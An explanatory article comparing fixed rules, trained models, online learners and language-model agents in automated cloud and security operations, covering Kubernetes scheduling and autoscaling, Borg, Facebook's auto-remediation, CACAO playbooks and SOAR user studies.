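# Rule-based and learned decisions in automated cloud and security operations

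## How automated operations work, and what counts as a learned decision

Automated operations is the practice of letting software run, repair and defend computer systems without a person approving each step. It is common in cloud operations, which keeps rented computing capacity and the programs on it running, and in security operations centers (SOCs), the teams that watch an organization's alerts and respond to intrusions. In both, software restarts programs, adds machines, blocks network traffic and locks accounts, often within seconds. Much of this software follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. Some of it relies on models trained on data and, more recently, on language models that choose their own next step. The difference is easy to miss from outside because a restarted server looks the same either way.

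### Cloud operations and the SOC

A cloud provider runs many customers' programs on each of its servers. Engineers or software must pick a server for each program, start extra copies of a service when demand rises, and deal with full disks, failed hardware and bad releases. Engineers record how to handle these tasks and faults in written procedures called runbooks. A runbook might list steps such as checking a reading, restarting a service, and calling the database team if the restart fails. An automated runbook is one that software executes.

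*Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (Bridges, Rice and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual daily work of a security operations center (SOC), which starts from alerts. Firewalls, malware scanners and intrusion detectors produce large volumes of records (up to 100 gigabytes a day at one SOC the researchers visited), which most SOCs gather in a single searchable platform. Junior analysts triage the alerts, following a roughly scripted procedure to decide whether each one is safe to ignore. Those that aren't usually go to a more experienced analyst, who investigates by piecing together the logins, network connections and running programs around the suspicious event. Containment means stopping the damage from spreading, for instance by disconnecting an infected machine from the network.

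The security counterpart of a runbook is a playbook, a workflow of checks and actions that an alert starts. Playbooks run on SOAR platforms (security orchestration, automation and response), which connect a SOC's separate tools so that one workflow can use them all. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes playbooks as conditional logic, in which an alert with certain features triggers a certain action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives examples of automated responses that include quarantining a system, blocking its traffic and revoking a user's credentials. The Directorate also warns that a badly configured platform may misclassify ordinary behavior as an attack and isolate systems that people need.

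### The control loop

Most of this software runs as a control loop, which repeatedly measures a system, compares it with a goal and acts on the difference. The documentation for Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many servers, uses a thermostat as an example in *Controllers*. Someone sets the desired temperature, and the thermostat reads the actual temperature and switches the heating on or off to bring the two closer together.

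In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) gave the loop the form that operations researchers still use. Both worked at IBM, which took the word "autonomic" from the part of the nervous system that controls heart rate without conscious attention. In their design, people set the policies, and software called an autonomic manager runs a resource such as a database or a group of servers. The software monitors the resource, analyzes the readings, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge at each step.

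Huebscher and McCann (2008), in *A survey of Autonomic Computing*, describe a company that runs a website on a group of web servers. Monitoring collects the servers' response times. Analysis checks whether they meet a condition an administrator wrote, that 95% of response times exceed two seconds and spare capacity exists. If so, planning only requires reading the rest of the rule, "then increase the number of active web servers". Execution starts the servers, and the next readings show whether response times have fallen. Huebscher and McCann call this kind of rule an event-condition-action policy. Such policies can conflict. For example, the web servers and the application servers behind them may both qualify for more capacity when there is not enough for both, so the system needs another rule to decide which goes first. An administrator can also state only a goal, such as a response time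 under two seconds, and leave the autonomic manager to work out how to reach it.

A control loop has the same structure whether its analysis and planning steps use an if-then rule, a trained model or a language model, so the presence of a loop is not evidence of learning.

### Four kinds of decision-maker

The options are easiest to compare on a single problem: a server is running out of memory.

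A fixed rule is a mapping from situations to actions that people write and that changes only when people edit it. Kubernetes uses fixed rules to handle a memory shortage. On every server, a program called the kubelet checks the available memory, by default every ten seconds. If it falls below a threshold (on Linux, 100 mebibytes by default), the kubelet kills pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. Kubernetes' *Node-pressure Eviction* gives the order. Pods that use more memory than they requested go first, ranked by their assigned priority and then by the size of the excess. Pods that have stayed within their request go last, lowest priority first. There is no grace period, and Kubernetes then replaces pods that belong to a managed group. If memory runs out between two checks, the operating system kills the container with the highest score, which is the percentage of memory the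 container uses plus an adjustment for its class of service. An engineer who had the settings and the readings could work out beforehand which program would be killed.

A trained model frozen between releases learns its mapping from data, and the mapping then stays fixed until a person or a scheduled job installs a new version. *Online Memory Leak Detection in the Cloud-based Infrastructures* (Jindal, Staab and colleagues, 2021) presents Precog, an algorithm of this kind that detects memory leaks, faults in which a program keeps claiming memory and fails to release it. Precog trains on the past memory readings of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others). It finds the points where the readings changed abruptly, fits straight lines to the stretches between them, and stores the slope and duration of each trend that would have filled the memory within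 a set period, which was seven days in the experiments. Training can run once a day or once a week. Between training runs, Precog fits lines to new readings and raises a flag when a line is heading for full memory within the period and is both steeper and longer than a stored trend. Two machines with identical current readings can therefore get different results if only one of them has had a similar rise in memory use before. "Online" in the title refers to detection on live readings, and the stored trends do not change while detection runs.

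An online learner, by contrast, updates its mapping while it operates. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) presents an experimental one called SmartMemory, which finds blocks of memory that a server can move to remote memory without much loss of performance. Moving them frees space before a shortage becomes acute. SmartMemory samples which blocks each virtual machine has touched, as often as every 300 milliseconds, and learns with a multi-armed bandit, a method that tries alternatives, scores the results and shifts toward whatever has worked best. It has to learn on the server itself because scanning one 16-gigabyte virtual machine at that rate produces 100 megabytes of records a minute, too much to send elsewhere without disturbing customers. A centrally trained model would also always be out of date for workloads that change within seconds or less. Wang and colleagues point out that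 nobody can fully vet an online learner in advance, because it learns after deployment from workloads whose properties nobody knew beforehand.

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each query or action based on what the last step returned. (Cloud engineers, including Wang and colleagues, also use "agent" for any small management program on a server.) *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in running online services, describes a memory fault that suits this kind of system. A new release of a payment service keeps objects in a cache that has no size limit. As memory fills, the program pauses more and more often to free memory, payments slow down, and the checkout service retries them, which adds traffic and slows everything further. An agent could start from the slow payments, query the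 records of individual requests, notice the growth in memory, look up recent deployments and identify the release as the cause. Restarting the service would help for a while, but rolling back the release would remove the cause. On the same server, the kubelet's rule can only kill the program, after which the replacement's cache starts to fill.

Zhao and colleagues write the agent's choice at time t as

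dₜ ∼ π(Bₜ, O₀:ₜ, Gₜ, Kₜ, T, P)

The decision dₜ may be a query, a test, an action, a handover to a person, or a stop. The agent's policy π selects it based on the remaining candidate causes (B), all observations so far (O), a map of service dependencies (G), operational knowledge such as runbooks (K), the catalog of tools (T), and the current permissions (P). An action must also belong to the set that the agent may carry out without a new human decision. Further evidence can narrow the candidate causes but cannot enlarge this set of actions.

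### Responsive, learned and adaptive

Three properties of automated operations are easy to confuse. A system is responsive if it gives different outputs for different inputs. Nearly all operational software is responsive, but a script that restarts a service at 2 a.m. every day, regardless of the service's condition, is not. A decision is learned if training on data produced its whole mapping from situation to action, or the part of the mapping that determines the outcome. A system is adaptive if it can change its mapping with experience in operation, or compose a response that nobody listed in advance.

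A typical autoscaler, the software that adds servers as load rises and removes them as it falls, responds to load but does not learn from it. Its activity may vary enormously over a day, but only because the load does, and the same load in the same conditions next year will bring the same number of servers. If an engineer studies a year of traffic and then picks a better threshold by hand, the autoscaler's decisions are still not learned, because a person wrote the rule.

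| Decision-maker | Memory example | Responsive | Learned | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Kubernetes' eviction threshold | Yes | No | No |
| Trained model, frozen between releases | Precog | Yes | Yes | No |
| Online learner | SmartMemory | Yes | Yes | Yes, by updating in operation |
| Language-model agent | Tracing the payment fault | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can compose its own response |

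A language model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it works on an incident, so an agent built on one is adaptive mainly because it can put together a sequence of steps that no engineer wrote down. If it can only choose among three approved restarts, its decisions are still learned, but it is not adaptive. SmartMemory is adaptive in a much narrower way, since it continually revises its estimates but uses them only to decide which memory should stay and which can go. Adaptation does not require learning. A conventional planning program that searches for a way to reach an administrator's goal may find a combination of steps nobody listed, without using any training data. A model that retrains itself every night and goes straight into service is hard to distinguish from a slow online learner. Legal and formal tests exist for such borderline cases.

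Published work uses terms like "adaptive" and "agentic" more loosely. Huebscher and McCann treat "autonomic", "self-managing" and "self-adaptive" as interchangeable, so under their usage the two-second web server rule counts as self-adaptive. Zhao and colleagues call a system agentic if it has at least two of four features. These include an explicit operational goal and a decision to stop, escalate or act on new evidence, so the definition, read literally, comes close to including a thermostat. A paper that reports "adaptive" or "agentic" automation may therefore be describing an if-then rule, and readers have to check the mechanism to tell whether its decisions are learned.

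### Authority

Zhao and colleagues treat a system's authority, meaning how much it may do on its own, as separate from these properties. They grade it by the strongest action the system takes without a new human decision.

| Level | What the system may do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Score, classify or rank the data it receives | Interpret the result and act |
| L1, copilot | Retrieve, summarize, explain and recommend | Select the evidence and carry out every action |
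| L2, read-only investigator | Query readings and records repeatedly, choosing each query itself | Approve the conclusions and make all changes |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepare a limited action, or execute one that a person has explicitly approved | Authorize the change |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and execute reversible actions that people approved in advance | Set the policy and review exceptions |

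Each successive level needs stronger safeguards. A copilot should cite its evidence, a supervised operator needs a preview and a way to roll back, and a closed loop needs a kill switch and firm limits on what it can affect. Mohsin and colleagues propose a five-level scale for SOCs too, but theirs runs from manual work to full autonomy, so the level numbers on the two scales are not equivalent.

The memory case shows that a simple system can stand higher on this ladder than a sophisticated one. In 2003, Kephart and Chess expected automation to gain authority in stages. It would first collect information, then advise, and later act on lower-level decisions as the technology improved and people came to trust it more. The kubelet's eviction rule only compares two numbers and sorts a list, yet it ends customers' programs without anyone's approval, even where the owners have configured a disruption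 budget, which limits how many copies of their program may be down at once. That is L4 authority over production, although the fit is loose, because the rule investigates nothing and a killed program may lose work that its replacement cannot recover. An agent that can trace the same shortage back through retries and stalled payments to a faulty release may have only read access, which puts it at L2. Precog, which is learned, only raises a flag and sits at L0.

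A system's authority is also separate from its breadth. Its action set is the list of actions it is technically able and permitted to take, and two systems at L4 can have very different action sets. For example, one may be able to restart a single service, while the other can also reroute traffic and roll back releases.

L4 is the only level at which software changes production without a person approving the particular change, and L4 software need not have learned anything. Much of the action in clouds and SOCs is unreviewed, but we cannot infer from this how much of it is adaptive. Nor can we infer how much embedded leverage an AI system has, meaning how much it could change in the world through the operational access it already holds.

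## Schedulers and autoscalers that follow fixed rules

Besides the kubelet's eviction rule, Kubernetes uses fixed rules for two more routine capacity decisions, both made without anyone's approval. The scheduler picks a machine for each new pod, and the horizontal autoscaler sets how many copies of a program should run.

### How the scheduler places a pod

A new pod enters a queue to be assigned a machine. Kubernetes sorts this queue by priority unless an administrator configures another order. According to Kubernetes' *Scheduling Framework*, each attempt to place a pod consists of a scheduling cycle, which chooses the machine, and a binding cycle, which carries out the choice. Scheduling cycles run one at a time.

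The scheduling cycle begins with filtering, in which small components called plugins reject machines that cannot run the pod. One plugin compares each machine's free processor time and memory with the amounts the pod requests. Another checks that the network ports the pod needs are free, and another rejects machines that an administrator has closed to new pods. Once one plugin rejects a machine, the scheduler skips the remaining checks for it. If no machine passes, the scheduler can try preemption, evicting lower-priority pods to make room. If that fails too, the pod waits for a change in the cluster that might let it fit, such as a new machine.

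The scheduler then ranks the machines that passed. Each scoring plugin gives each machine a number, which the scheduler multiplies by the plugin's weight and adds to that machine's total. The scheduler picks the machine with the highest total and breaks ties at random. By default, one plugin favors machines with plenty of unused capacity, one favors machines that already hold the files the program needs to start, and one favors machines that match a preference the pod's owner has stated.

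The weights can determine which machine the scheduler picks. Suppose a pod's owner prefers machines with fast disks. Machine A scores 90 for unused capacity and 30 for the preference, while machine B scores 50 and 60. With a weight of 1 on capacity and 2 on the preference, B wins by 170 to 150. If both weights were 1, A would win by 120 to 110.

After choosing a machine, the scheduler reserves the capacity so that no other pod can claim it. It then records the assignment with Kubernetes' central server, a step called binding, and the kubelet on that machine starts the program. A plugin can delay or refuse the pod just before binding, and a refused pod returns to the queue.

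The developers of Kubernetes choose the default weights, and a cluster administrator can change them in a configuration file, switch plugins off or add new ones. Kubernetes' *Scheduling* lists three defaults that the developers have raised. The two plugins for placement preferences went from 1 to 2, and the plugin for taints (marks on a machine that repel pods) went from 1 to 3. The scheduler never adjusts a weight in response to bad placements. If its rules keep putting two programs that slow each other down on the same machine, it will continue to do so until somebody edits the rules.

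### Google's Borg

Kubernetes grew out of Google's experience with Borg, which has placed Google's own programs on machines since 2005, according to a 2017 post on the Muratbuffalo blog. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes a scheduler with the same main steps as the one in Kubernetes. Borg's scheduler goes through waiting tasks from high to low priority, taking turns among users at each level, then finds the machines that could run each task and scores them.

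Google's engineers rewrote Borg's scoring rule over the years. An early version spread tasks across all machines, which left room for sudden load but few machines with enough space for a large task. The opposite policy, filling each machine as tightly as possible, hurt programs with bursts of load and any program whose owner had underestimated its needs. Google settled on a hybrid that packed machines about 3–5% more efficiently than the tight-packing policy did.

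If the best machine for a new task lacks space, Borg kills lower-priority tasks there, starting with the lowest, until the new task fits, and then puts the killed tasks back in the queue. Each displaced task could then displace a slightly less important one, setting off a cascade. Google's engineers prevented most of these cascades with a rule that bars production tasks from displacing one another.

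The scale was already large in 2015. A typical Borg cell, the group of machines that one scheduler serves, had about 10,000 machines, and Verma and colleagues write that Google's engineers could each manage a few tens of thousands. Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020), in *Borg: the Next Generation*, studied records from eight cells with 96,400 machines in total. Users submitted jobs in May 2019 at 3.7 times the 2011 rate, and the number of tasks that needed a machine had grown sevenfold, yet the time the scheduler took to find places was largely unchanged. (By then Google also had Autopilot, which predicts each job's resource use and adjusts its limits.)

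### Reconciliation

Kubernetes relies on reconciliation, in which people declare a state for the cluster and control loops called controllers keep bringing the actual state back to it. If an engineer declares that four copies of a web server should run and the machine under one of them fails, a controller detects that only three remain and sends the central server a request to create a pod. The scheduler chooses a machine for the pod, and the kubelet on that machine starts it. Neither the scheduler nor the autoscaler starts programs itself. Kubernetes uses many simple controllers, each responsible for one aspect of the cluster, and labels on the pods keep one controller from deleting pods that belong to another.

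Reconciliation is robust because the controller takes the same steps whether the copy disappeared after a power cut, a crash or an accidental deletion.

Reconciliation carries out a mistaken declaration as reliably as a correct one. An engineer may turn on autoscaling but still have a configuration file that sets the number of pods to four. Whenever someone reapplies the file, Kubernetes resets the number to four and the autoscaler then changes it again. Deleting the line can be worse, because the number then defaults to one and Kubernetes starts shutting down all the other pods. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* covers both problems and gives a safe procedure for removing the line.

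### The autoscaler's formula

The horizontal autoscaler is itself a controller. Every 15 seconds by default, it reads a metric such as CPU utilization, which is the processor time the pods use as a percentage of the amount they requested. It averages the readings across the program's pods and calculates how many copies, or replicas, should run:

desired replicas = ⌈current replicas × current metric ÷ target metric⌉

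The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If four replicas average 90% and the target is 60%, the result is 4 × 90 ÷ 60 = 6. If the total work stays the same and spreads evenly, six replicas will average 60%. The autoscaler changes the declared number to six, then other controllers create two more pods and the scheduler places them.

Several other rules keep the number of replicas stable. Under one of them, the autoscaler does nothing if the current metric is within 10% of the target, which here means between 54% and 66%. Without this tolerance, the autoscaler would add a seventh replica when six were running at 61% (6 × 61 ÷ 60 = 6.1, which rounds up to 7), then remove it after a slight dip in load.

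The autoscaler also delays reductions. It uses the highest number of replicas it has calculated in the past five minutes, so if load halves for one minute, the formula gives three replicas but all six keep running. The delay stops the autoscaler from deleting pods that it would have to recreate moments later, but it can leave unneeded pods running for up to five minutes. Increases take effect immediately, although by default the autoscaler can at most double the number of replicas or add four, whichever is more, every 15 seconds.

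Kubernetes also makes smaller scaling changes when readings are missing. If three of four pods report 90% and the fourth reports nothing, the autoscaler counts the missing pod as idle. The average drops to 67.5%, and the formula gives five replicas instead of six. For a reduction, the autoscaler counts the missing pod as exactly on target. If an engineer has set several metrics, it runs the formula for each and uses the largest result.

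### Steps, targets and schedules

Keeping a metric near a chosen value, as this formula does, is called target tracking. Engineers can also write a threshold step, which adds or removes a fixed number of replicas when a metric crosses a set value, or a schedule, which sets the number of replicas according to the time. The web server rule that Huebscher and McCann describe is a threshold step.

| Kind of rule | Example | Response to four replicas at 90% |
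|---|---|---|
| Threshold steps | Above 70%, add one; below 40%, remove one | Five replicas at 72%, then six at 60% |
| Target tracking | Keep the average at 60% | Six replicas in one move |
| Schedule | Run six from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | Six in the daytime, no change at night |

Threshold steps are easy to predict, and the gap between the two thresholds works as a tolerance band. However, someone has to choose the thresholds and the size of each step, and a large surge takes several rounds to absorb. Target tracking sizes the change automatically, but it only works well if the metric falls roughly in proportion as replicas are added. A queue of unprocessed orders, for example, may keep growing for a while after replicas are added. A schedule can have capacity ready before the morning rush, which the other two cannot, but it won't respond to a surge at midnight. Engineers can combine these methods,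 for example by using a schedule to raise the minimum number of replicas and target tracking to add more.

### Where the rules break down

A reactive rule starts late because the load has to rise before the metric does. *SLO-Scaler* (2026), which proposes an autoscaler that forecasts demand, puts the feedback delay of threshold-based scaling at 30 to 90 seconds. New replicas then need time to start. In *Key Considerations for Auto-Scaling*, Dashtbani and Tahvildari (2025) tested autoscalers on Sock Shop, a demonstration online store, and found that its shopping cart service took nearly five minutes to start under default settings, so a short burst of customers could end before a new replica was ready.

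The same cart service set off a runaway loop. Dashtbani and Tahvildari gave the Kubernetes autoscaler a CPU target of 50% and sent the store no traffic, yet the number of replicas rose. The cart service is a Java program that uses a lot of processor time while it starts. The autoscaler treated this spike as load and added replicas, which caused more spikes as they started. Kubernetes can ignore CPU readings from pods that are still starting, but this relies on a check that reports when a pod is ready. The cart service did not provide one until the researchers changed its settings.

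A metric can also stop reflecting how much capacity is needed. When the cart service failed during a login, Sock Shop's front end logged the error and reported success anyway. Response times then looked excellent because the failed service answered immediately, so an autoscaler that used them would not have acted. Similarly, if a pod contains a busy web server and an idle logging program, its overall utilization may stay below the target while the web server is overloaded. Kubernetes lets engineers scale on the web server's usage alone, but they have to notice the problem first.

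Other failures occur because the usual autoscaler sets the number of replicas for each service separately. Applications often consist of microservices, small programs that call one another. A login to Sock Shop, for example, involves both a user service and the cart service. Dashtbani and Tahvildari found that adding replicas of a slow user service could overload the cart service, so customers still waited.

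### COLA and the comparisons that followed

Sachidananda and Sivaraman (2021), in *Collective Autoscaling for Cloud Microservices*, tried to solve this problem with COLA, an autoscaler that sets the number of replicas for all of an application's microservices together. They first showed how much response times and machine counts depend on the CPU target an engineer picks. When Online Boutique, another demonstration store, received 400 requests a second, different targets gave median response times from 37 milliseconds on 88 virtual machines to 202 milliseconds on 13. A 50% target kept the median within 50 milliseconds at that load, but at 600 requests a second the target had to be lowered to 30% to achieve this.

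COLA searches for good settings before deployment. Trying every combination would be hopeless. With ten microservices and up to five machines for each, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, and at 30 to 60 seconds per measurement the search would take roughly 9 to 19 years. COLA instead applies a sample workload and picks the microservice whose CPU utilization rises most. It then tries different numbers of machines for that microservice with a multi-armed bandit, the method that SmartMemory uses, and scores each attempt by

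R = λ · min(l_target − l_obs, 0) − M

Here l_target is the response time the developer will accept, l_obs is the measured response time, M is the number of machines, and λ sets the penalty for each millisecond over the target. Responding faster than the target doesn't improve the score, so if λ is large, the best setting is the one that meets the target with the fewest machines. COLA moves on to the next most congested microservice until the whole application meets the target. In operation, it interpolates between the workloads it has tried and falls back on the default autoscalers for workloads too unlike them. Although training uses a bandit, the learned decisions stay fixed between training runs.

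Sachidananda and Sivaraman compared COLA, which they developed, with two versions of the Kubernetes autoscaler and three research autoscalers that use machine learning, which they adapted for the comparison. They tested five applications with between 1 and 64 microservices. COLA met the response-time target on 53 of 63 workloads, at an average cost 19.3% below the next cheapest autoscaler, and was the cheapest on 48 of those 53. The savings ranged from 1.3% on Sock Shop to 33.1% on Online Boutique. COLA also saved 14% on an application with only one microservice, where there was nothing to coordinate, so part of its advantage must have come from measuring how many machines a workload needs instead of relying on a CPU target.

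Results from later tests have been less consistent. Dashtbani and Tahvildari ran six autoscalers on Sock Shop's login service for ten hours each, using recorded traffic to the 1998 World Cup website. They counted how often response times exceeded a limit of 150 milliseconds. Such a limit is a service level objective (SLO), a performance target that a service's owner sets.

| Autoscaler | How it sets the number of replicas | SLO violations | CPU core-minutes |
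|---|---|---|---|
| PBScaler | Finds bottlenecks from the calls between services, then searches for a better allocation | 387 | 6,928 |
| Kubernetes default | Fixed CPU target | 1,563 | 11,754 |
| MicroScaler | Bayesian optimization, a search guided by earlier trials | 67,423 | 23,668 |
| Fixed-PID | Feedback control, tuned by a trained neural network | 98,320 | 10,630 |
| HEAT | Thresholds plus a short-term load forecast | 134,754 | 34,288 |
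| SHOWAR | Feedback control | 450,052 | 9,966 |

PBScaler, which uses a trained model to predict violations during its search, came first by a wide margin. But the default rule had fewer violations than the other four systems, including the three that forecast load, search from experience or use a neural network. PBScaler also had help from the researchers, who wrote in the map of calls between services by hand because they could not get an accurate one automatically.

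*ScaleBench* (Wang, Alam and Ullah, 2026) found the reverse. On Online Boutique, the Kubernetes autoscaler with a 50% CPU target let 1.0% of requests exceed a limit of 500 milliseconds, while PBScaler let 29.5% exceed it. PBScaler ran many replicas and still had frequent spikes in response time, which suggests it was adding capacity in the wrong places. The Kubernetes autoscaler did well partly because a 50% target keeps a lot of spare capacity. With an 80% target, it let 4.7% of requests exceed the limit. The figure was 4.5% for DAS, a research autoscaler that uses CPU thresholds and a probability function to add or remove replicas.

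The two tests differ in too many ways to settle which autoscaler is better. Wang, Alam and Ullah ran one application for 36 minutes on a cluster of two small virtual machines, and they had to retrain PBScaler's model for their setup. Dashtbani and Tahvildari used a powerful server and a much stricter limit. Developers of newer systems still report gains over the default, but from their own comparisons. *An SLO Driven and Cost-Aware Autoscaling Framework for Kubernetes* (2025), for example, reports up to 31% less time in violation and 18% lower cost. Wang, Alam and Ullah say the default is still the most widely used autoscaler for Kubernetes. The evidence suggests that learned autoscalers can save money on workloads they suit, but that a well-chosen fixed target is hard to beat reliably.

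### Many decisions from a small action set

An autoscaler that checks its metric every 15 seconds makes 5,760 decisions a day for each service. Each decision can only set one number, between a minimum and a maximum chosen by an engineer. The scheduler can only assign a pod to a machine, leave it waiting or evict other pods. Both systems operate at L4 on the scale of Zhao and colleagues. Some decisions by these systems stop programs that people are using.

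Fixed-rule schedulers and autoscalers work only toward the targets set in their configuration. The Kubernetes autoscaler cannot distinguish load worth serving from other load, and attackers can exploit this. Dashtbani and Tahvildari cite the YoYo attack, in which an attacker varies the traffic to make a service scale excessively and exhaust its resources. The autoscaler follows its formula correctly throughout, but it can't block the traffic or send a warning because its action set includes neither.

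A learned replacement for the formula would have the same limits. COLA and PBScaler may choose a better number of replicas than a CPU target does, but they still control only that number. To give either of them more control over a cluster, an engineer would have to connect it to other actions and permit it to take them.

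## Runbooks and security playbooks

An automated runbook usually has more actions available than an autoscaler. A runbook might take a server out of service, restart a database and request a new disk, and a security playbook might delete emails and lock accounts. Engineers still choose in advance which action follows which reading.

An experienced engineer can follow the instruction "If the server looks unhealthy, restart it," but a runbook that software executes needs more detail. It needs a trigger, the event that starts the procedure, such as three failed health checks in a row. Preconditions must hold before the software acts; for example, enough other servers must be running to carry the load. Parameters are the values that change from one run to the next, such as the server's name. Branches select the action, such as restarting the server after a first failure but replacing it if it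 has already restarted within the past hour. After the action, the runbook needs a check that the server works again and a rollback to undo the change if it made things worse. It also needs an escalation rule for handing the problem to a person if the written steps don't solve it.

### Facebook's automated repairs

Facebook introduced Facebook Auto-Remediation (FBAR) in 2011, several years before the term SOAR came into use. The engineer who built it had started by writing repair scripts when he had time, because the company was growing too fast for people to fix small, repetitive faults by hand.

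A post on Facebook's engineering blog describes how FBAR handles a web server whose hard disk fails. The monitoring system reports the fault as an alert. FBAR continuously checks for new alerts, matches each one to a workflow and queues a job. The job runs a series of small programs in a set order. These can read the server's hardware and configuration data, run commands on it, switch its power, and change its entry in the database that records which servers do what.

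The first program confirms that hardware has failed and classifies the fault as a disk failure. FBAR then skips the programs for other faults, takes the server out of production and flags it for a new part. A technician replaces the disk, which is the only step that needs a person, and marks the server as repaired. FBAR verifies that the server is ready and puts it back into production.

Facebook (2020) also mentions a safeguard that keeps enough capacity in service during repairs. Without such a precondition, a faulty monitoring program that reported every server as broken could lead FBAR to remove them all. (By 2021, some of FBAR's alerts came from machine-learning detectors, according to @Scale (2021), a site for engineers of large systems.)

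When the post appeared, two engineers maintained FBAR. It managed more than half of Facebook's infrastructure and, by the company's estimate, did the work of about 200 full-time administrators. The post does not explain how Facebook made that estimate. ACM Queue's *Fail at Scale*, also written from inside Facebook, gives indirect evidence that automated repair worked. Over six months, the only two weeks without an incident were Christmas week and the week when employees wrote performance reviews. Disks presumably fail as often in those weeks as in others, so machine failures alone probably caused few incidents. Most incidents seem to have come from changes people made, which a system for repairing broken servers does little to prevent.

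### The CACAO standard

FBAR's workflows were code for Facebook's own systems. The standards body OASIS developed a common format, CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations), to let organizations exchange security playbooks. *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, approved in November 2023, covers playbooks that run on a schedule, on request or in response to an event.

The format has eight types of step. Start and end steps mark the limits of the workflow, and an action step contains commands. An if-condition tests whether an expression is true, a while-condition repeats a branch while an expression is true, and a switch-condition picks a branch based on a variable's value. A parallel step starts several branches and waits for them all to finish. The last type runs another playbook.

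An action step also identifies who or what will carry out its commands. This may be a person, since CACAO allows manual commands. In one of OASIS's examples, a step tells someone to disconnect machines from the network. The step waits five seconds before it starts, fails if it is not finished within 60 seconds, and leads to different next steps on success and failure. If a step fails and its author has not specified what happens next, the playbook goes to a general exception handler, which could alert an analyst.

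A playbook author can write a precondition as an if-condition and a rollback as ordinary actions on the failure branch, since neither has its own step type. OASIS advises authors to consider rollback steps especially for parallel branches, because one branch may fail after another has changed something.

The CACAO standard leaves each implementation to decide what counts as success. COSSAS's *Executable playbooks*, the documentation for an open-source engine that runs CACAO playbooks, passes that decision to the component that executes the step. A firewall might report success as soon as it accepts a blocking rule, even if the attacker's traffic is taking another route. A playbook author who wants to know whether the attack has stopped has to add a separate check.

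### A reported phishing email

A phishing email tries to trick its recipient into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. The table shows a simple playbook for an email that an employee has reported. The thresholds are invented.

| Step | CACAO type | Question or action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start, then action | Record the email's sender, links and attachments | Go to 2 |
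| 2 | If-condition | Is it one of the company's own training emails? | Yes: thank the employee and end. No: go to 3 |
| 3 | Parallel | Look up the links and attachments in threat databases; search for other copies | Success: go to 4. Failure or timeout: analyst |
| 4 | Switch-condition | What did the databases return? | Malicious: go to 5. Harmless: tell the employee and end. Unknown: analyst |
| 5 | If-condition | Are there over 200 copies, or is the sender a business partner? | Yes: ask an analyst to approve step 6. No: go to 6 |
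| 6 | Action | Quarantine every copy and block the links | Success: go to 7. Failure: analyst |
| 7 | If-condition | Did anyone open a link? | Yes: lock the account until its owner sets a new password, then go to 8. No: go to 8 |
| 8 | If-condition | Does a new search find copies outside quarantine? | Yes: analyst. No: close the ticket |

Suppose a fake invoice reaches 12 employees, and a database lists its link as malicious. The playbook quarantines all 12 copies and requires the one employee who opened the link to set a new password. If the attacker had registered the website that morning, the databases would probably have returned nothing, and the email would have waited for an analyst. If an analyst later decides that a quarantined email was harmless, a short rollback can release the copies and unblock the links, but an employee who was locked out for an hour has still lost that time.

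Step 5 is there because an automatic block can do more damage than the email. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) warns against turning alerts directly into blocking rules where people share a network address or addresses are reassigned. A rule aimed at one attacker may also block everyone else using that address.

An analyst could use this table and the lookup results to work out in advance what the playbook would do. Most small cases run at L4, while those that need approval in step 5 run at L3. If a trained model supplied the verdict in step 4, the decision to quarantine would count as learned, but the workflow around it would still be fixed.

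### SOAR products and the Oak Ridge study

Bridges and colleagues say that Gartner, a technology advisory firm, coined the term SOAR in 2017. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, dates it to 2015 and says Gartner updated it in 2017. IBM describes SOAR as a merger of three earlier types of product: software that connects and automates security tools, software that tracks incidents, and software that collects information about known threats. Gartner predicted that 30% of organizations with more than five security staff would use SOAR by the end of 2022, up from under 5%.

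Bridges and colleagues, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ran what they describe as the first hands-on user study of these products. They released it in 2022 and revised it in 2023. The US Navy funded the work as a competition with a $750,000 prize, and Navy staff had chosen six commercial tools from 11 submissions based on videos. The 24 participants were 21 Navy analysts from four SOCs and three people from the laboratory. They completed 68 tests, each with one person using one tool or none, and spent more than 200 hours on investigations.

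The researchers built a network of about 50 virtual machines, installed the usual security software, and ran real attacks on vulnerable programs. Each vendor had 13 business days to prepare and install its tool, the last seven of them in the test network. The vendors received the investigation procedures in advance and built playbooks to match. In the baseline tests, analysts followed the same procedures by hand, without a SOAR tool.

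| Task | Time by hand | Result with SOAR tools |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an intrusion alert is real and find the affected machines | About one hour | No times in minutes |
| Classify a suspicious file and act on the verdict | About 15 minutes | Almost instantaneous |
| Examine recorded traffic from a suspicious address and write a report | At least one hour | No times in minutes |

To compare tasks, Bridges and colleagues converted most results to scores between 0 and 1, so the study gives no average number of minutes saved. Four of the six tools clearly reduced investigation time, and the other two did about as well as the baseline. File classification gained the most because the tools could automate the whole sequence, from fetching the file to recording the result.

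All six tools scored below the baseline on the accuracy and completeness of tickets, the written records of each investigation. Some tools filled in a field during one investigation and left it blank in the next. A faster investigation with a poor ticket can cause delays later, when another analyst takes over or someone has to explain why the SOC isolated a machine.

The researchers caution that the results depend heavily on configuration. A working SOC would adjust its tool over many rounds, and they think better configuration and training could probably fix the problems with the tickets. In the tests, tools that connected well to data sources and the ticketing system at installation tended to be faster, while tools whose playbooks had looked well configured tended to be slower. A good demonstration may therefore be a poor guide to daily use.

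Analysts also did slightly worse, on average, with the tools they preferred. In a survey before the tests, they wanted automation more than any other feature. After using the tools, several worried that too much was automatic, and one wanted to review tickets before they closed.

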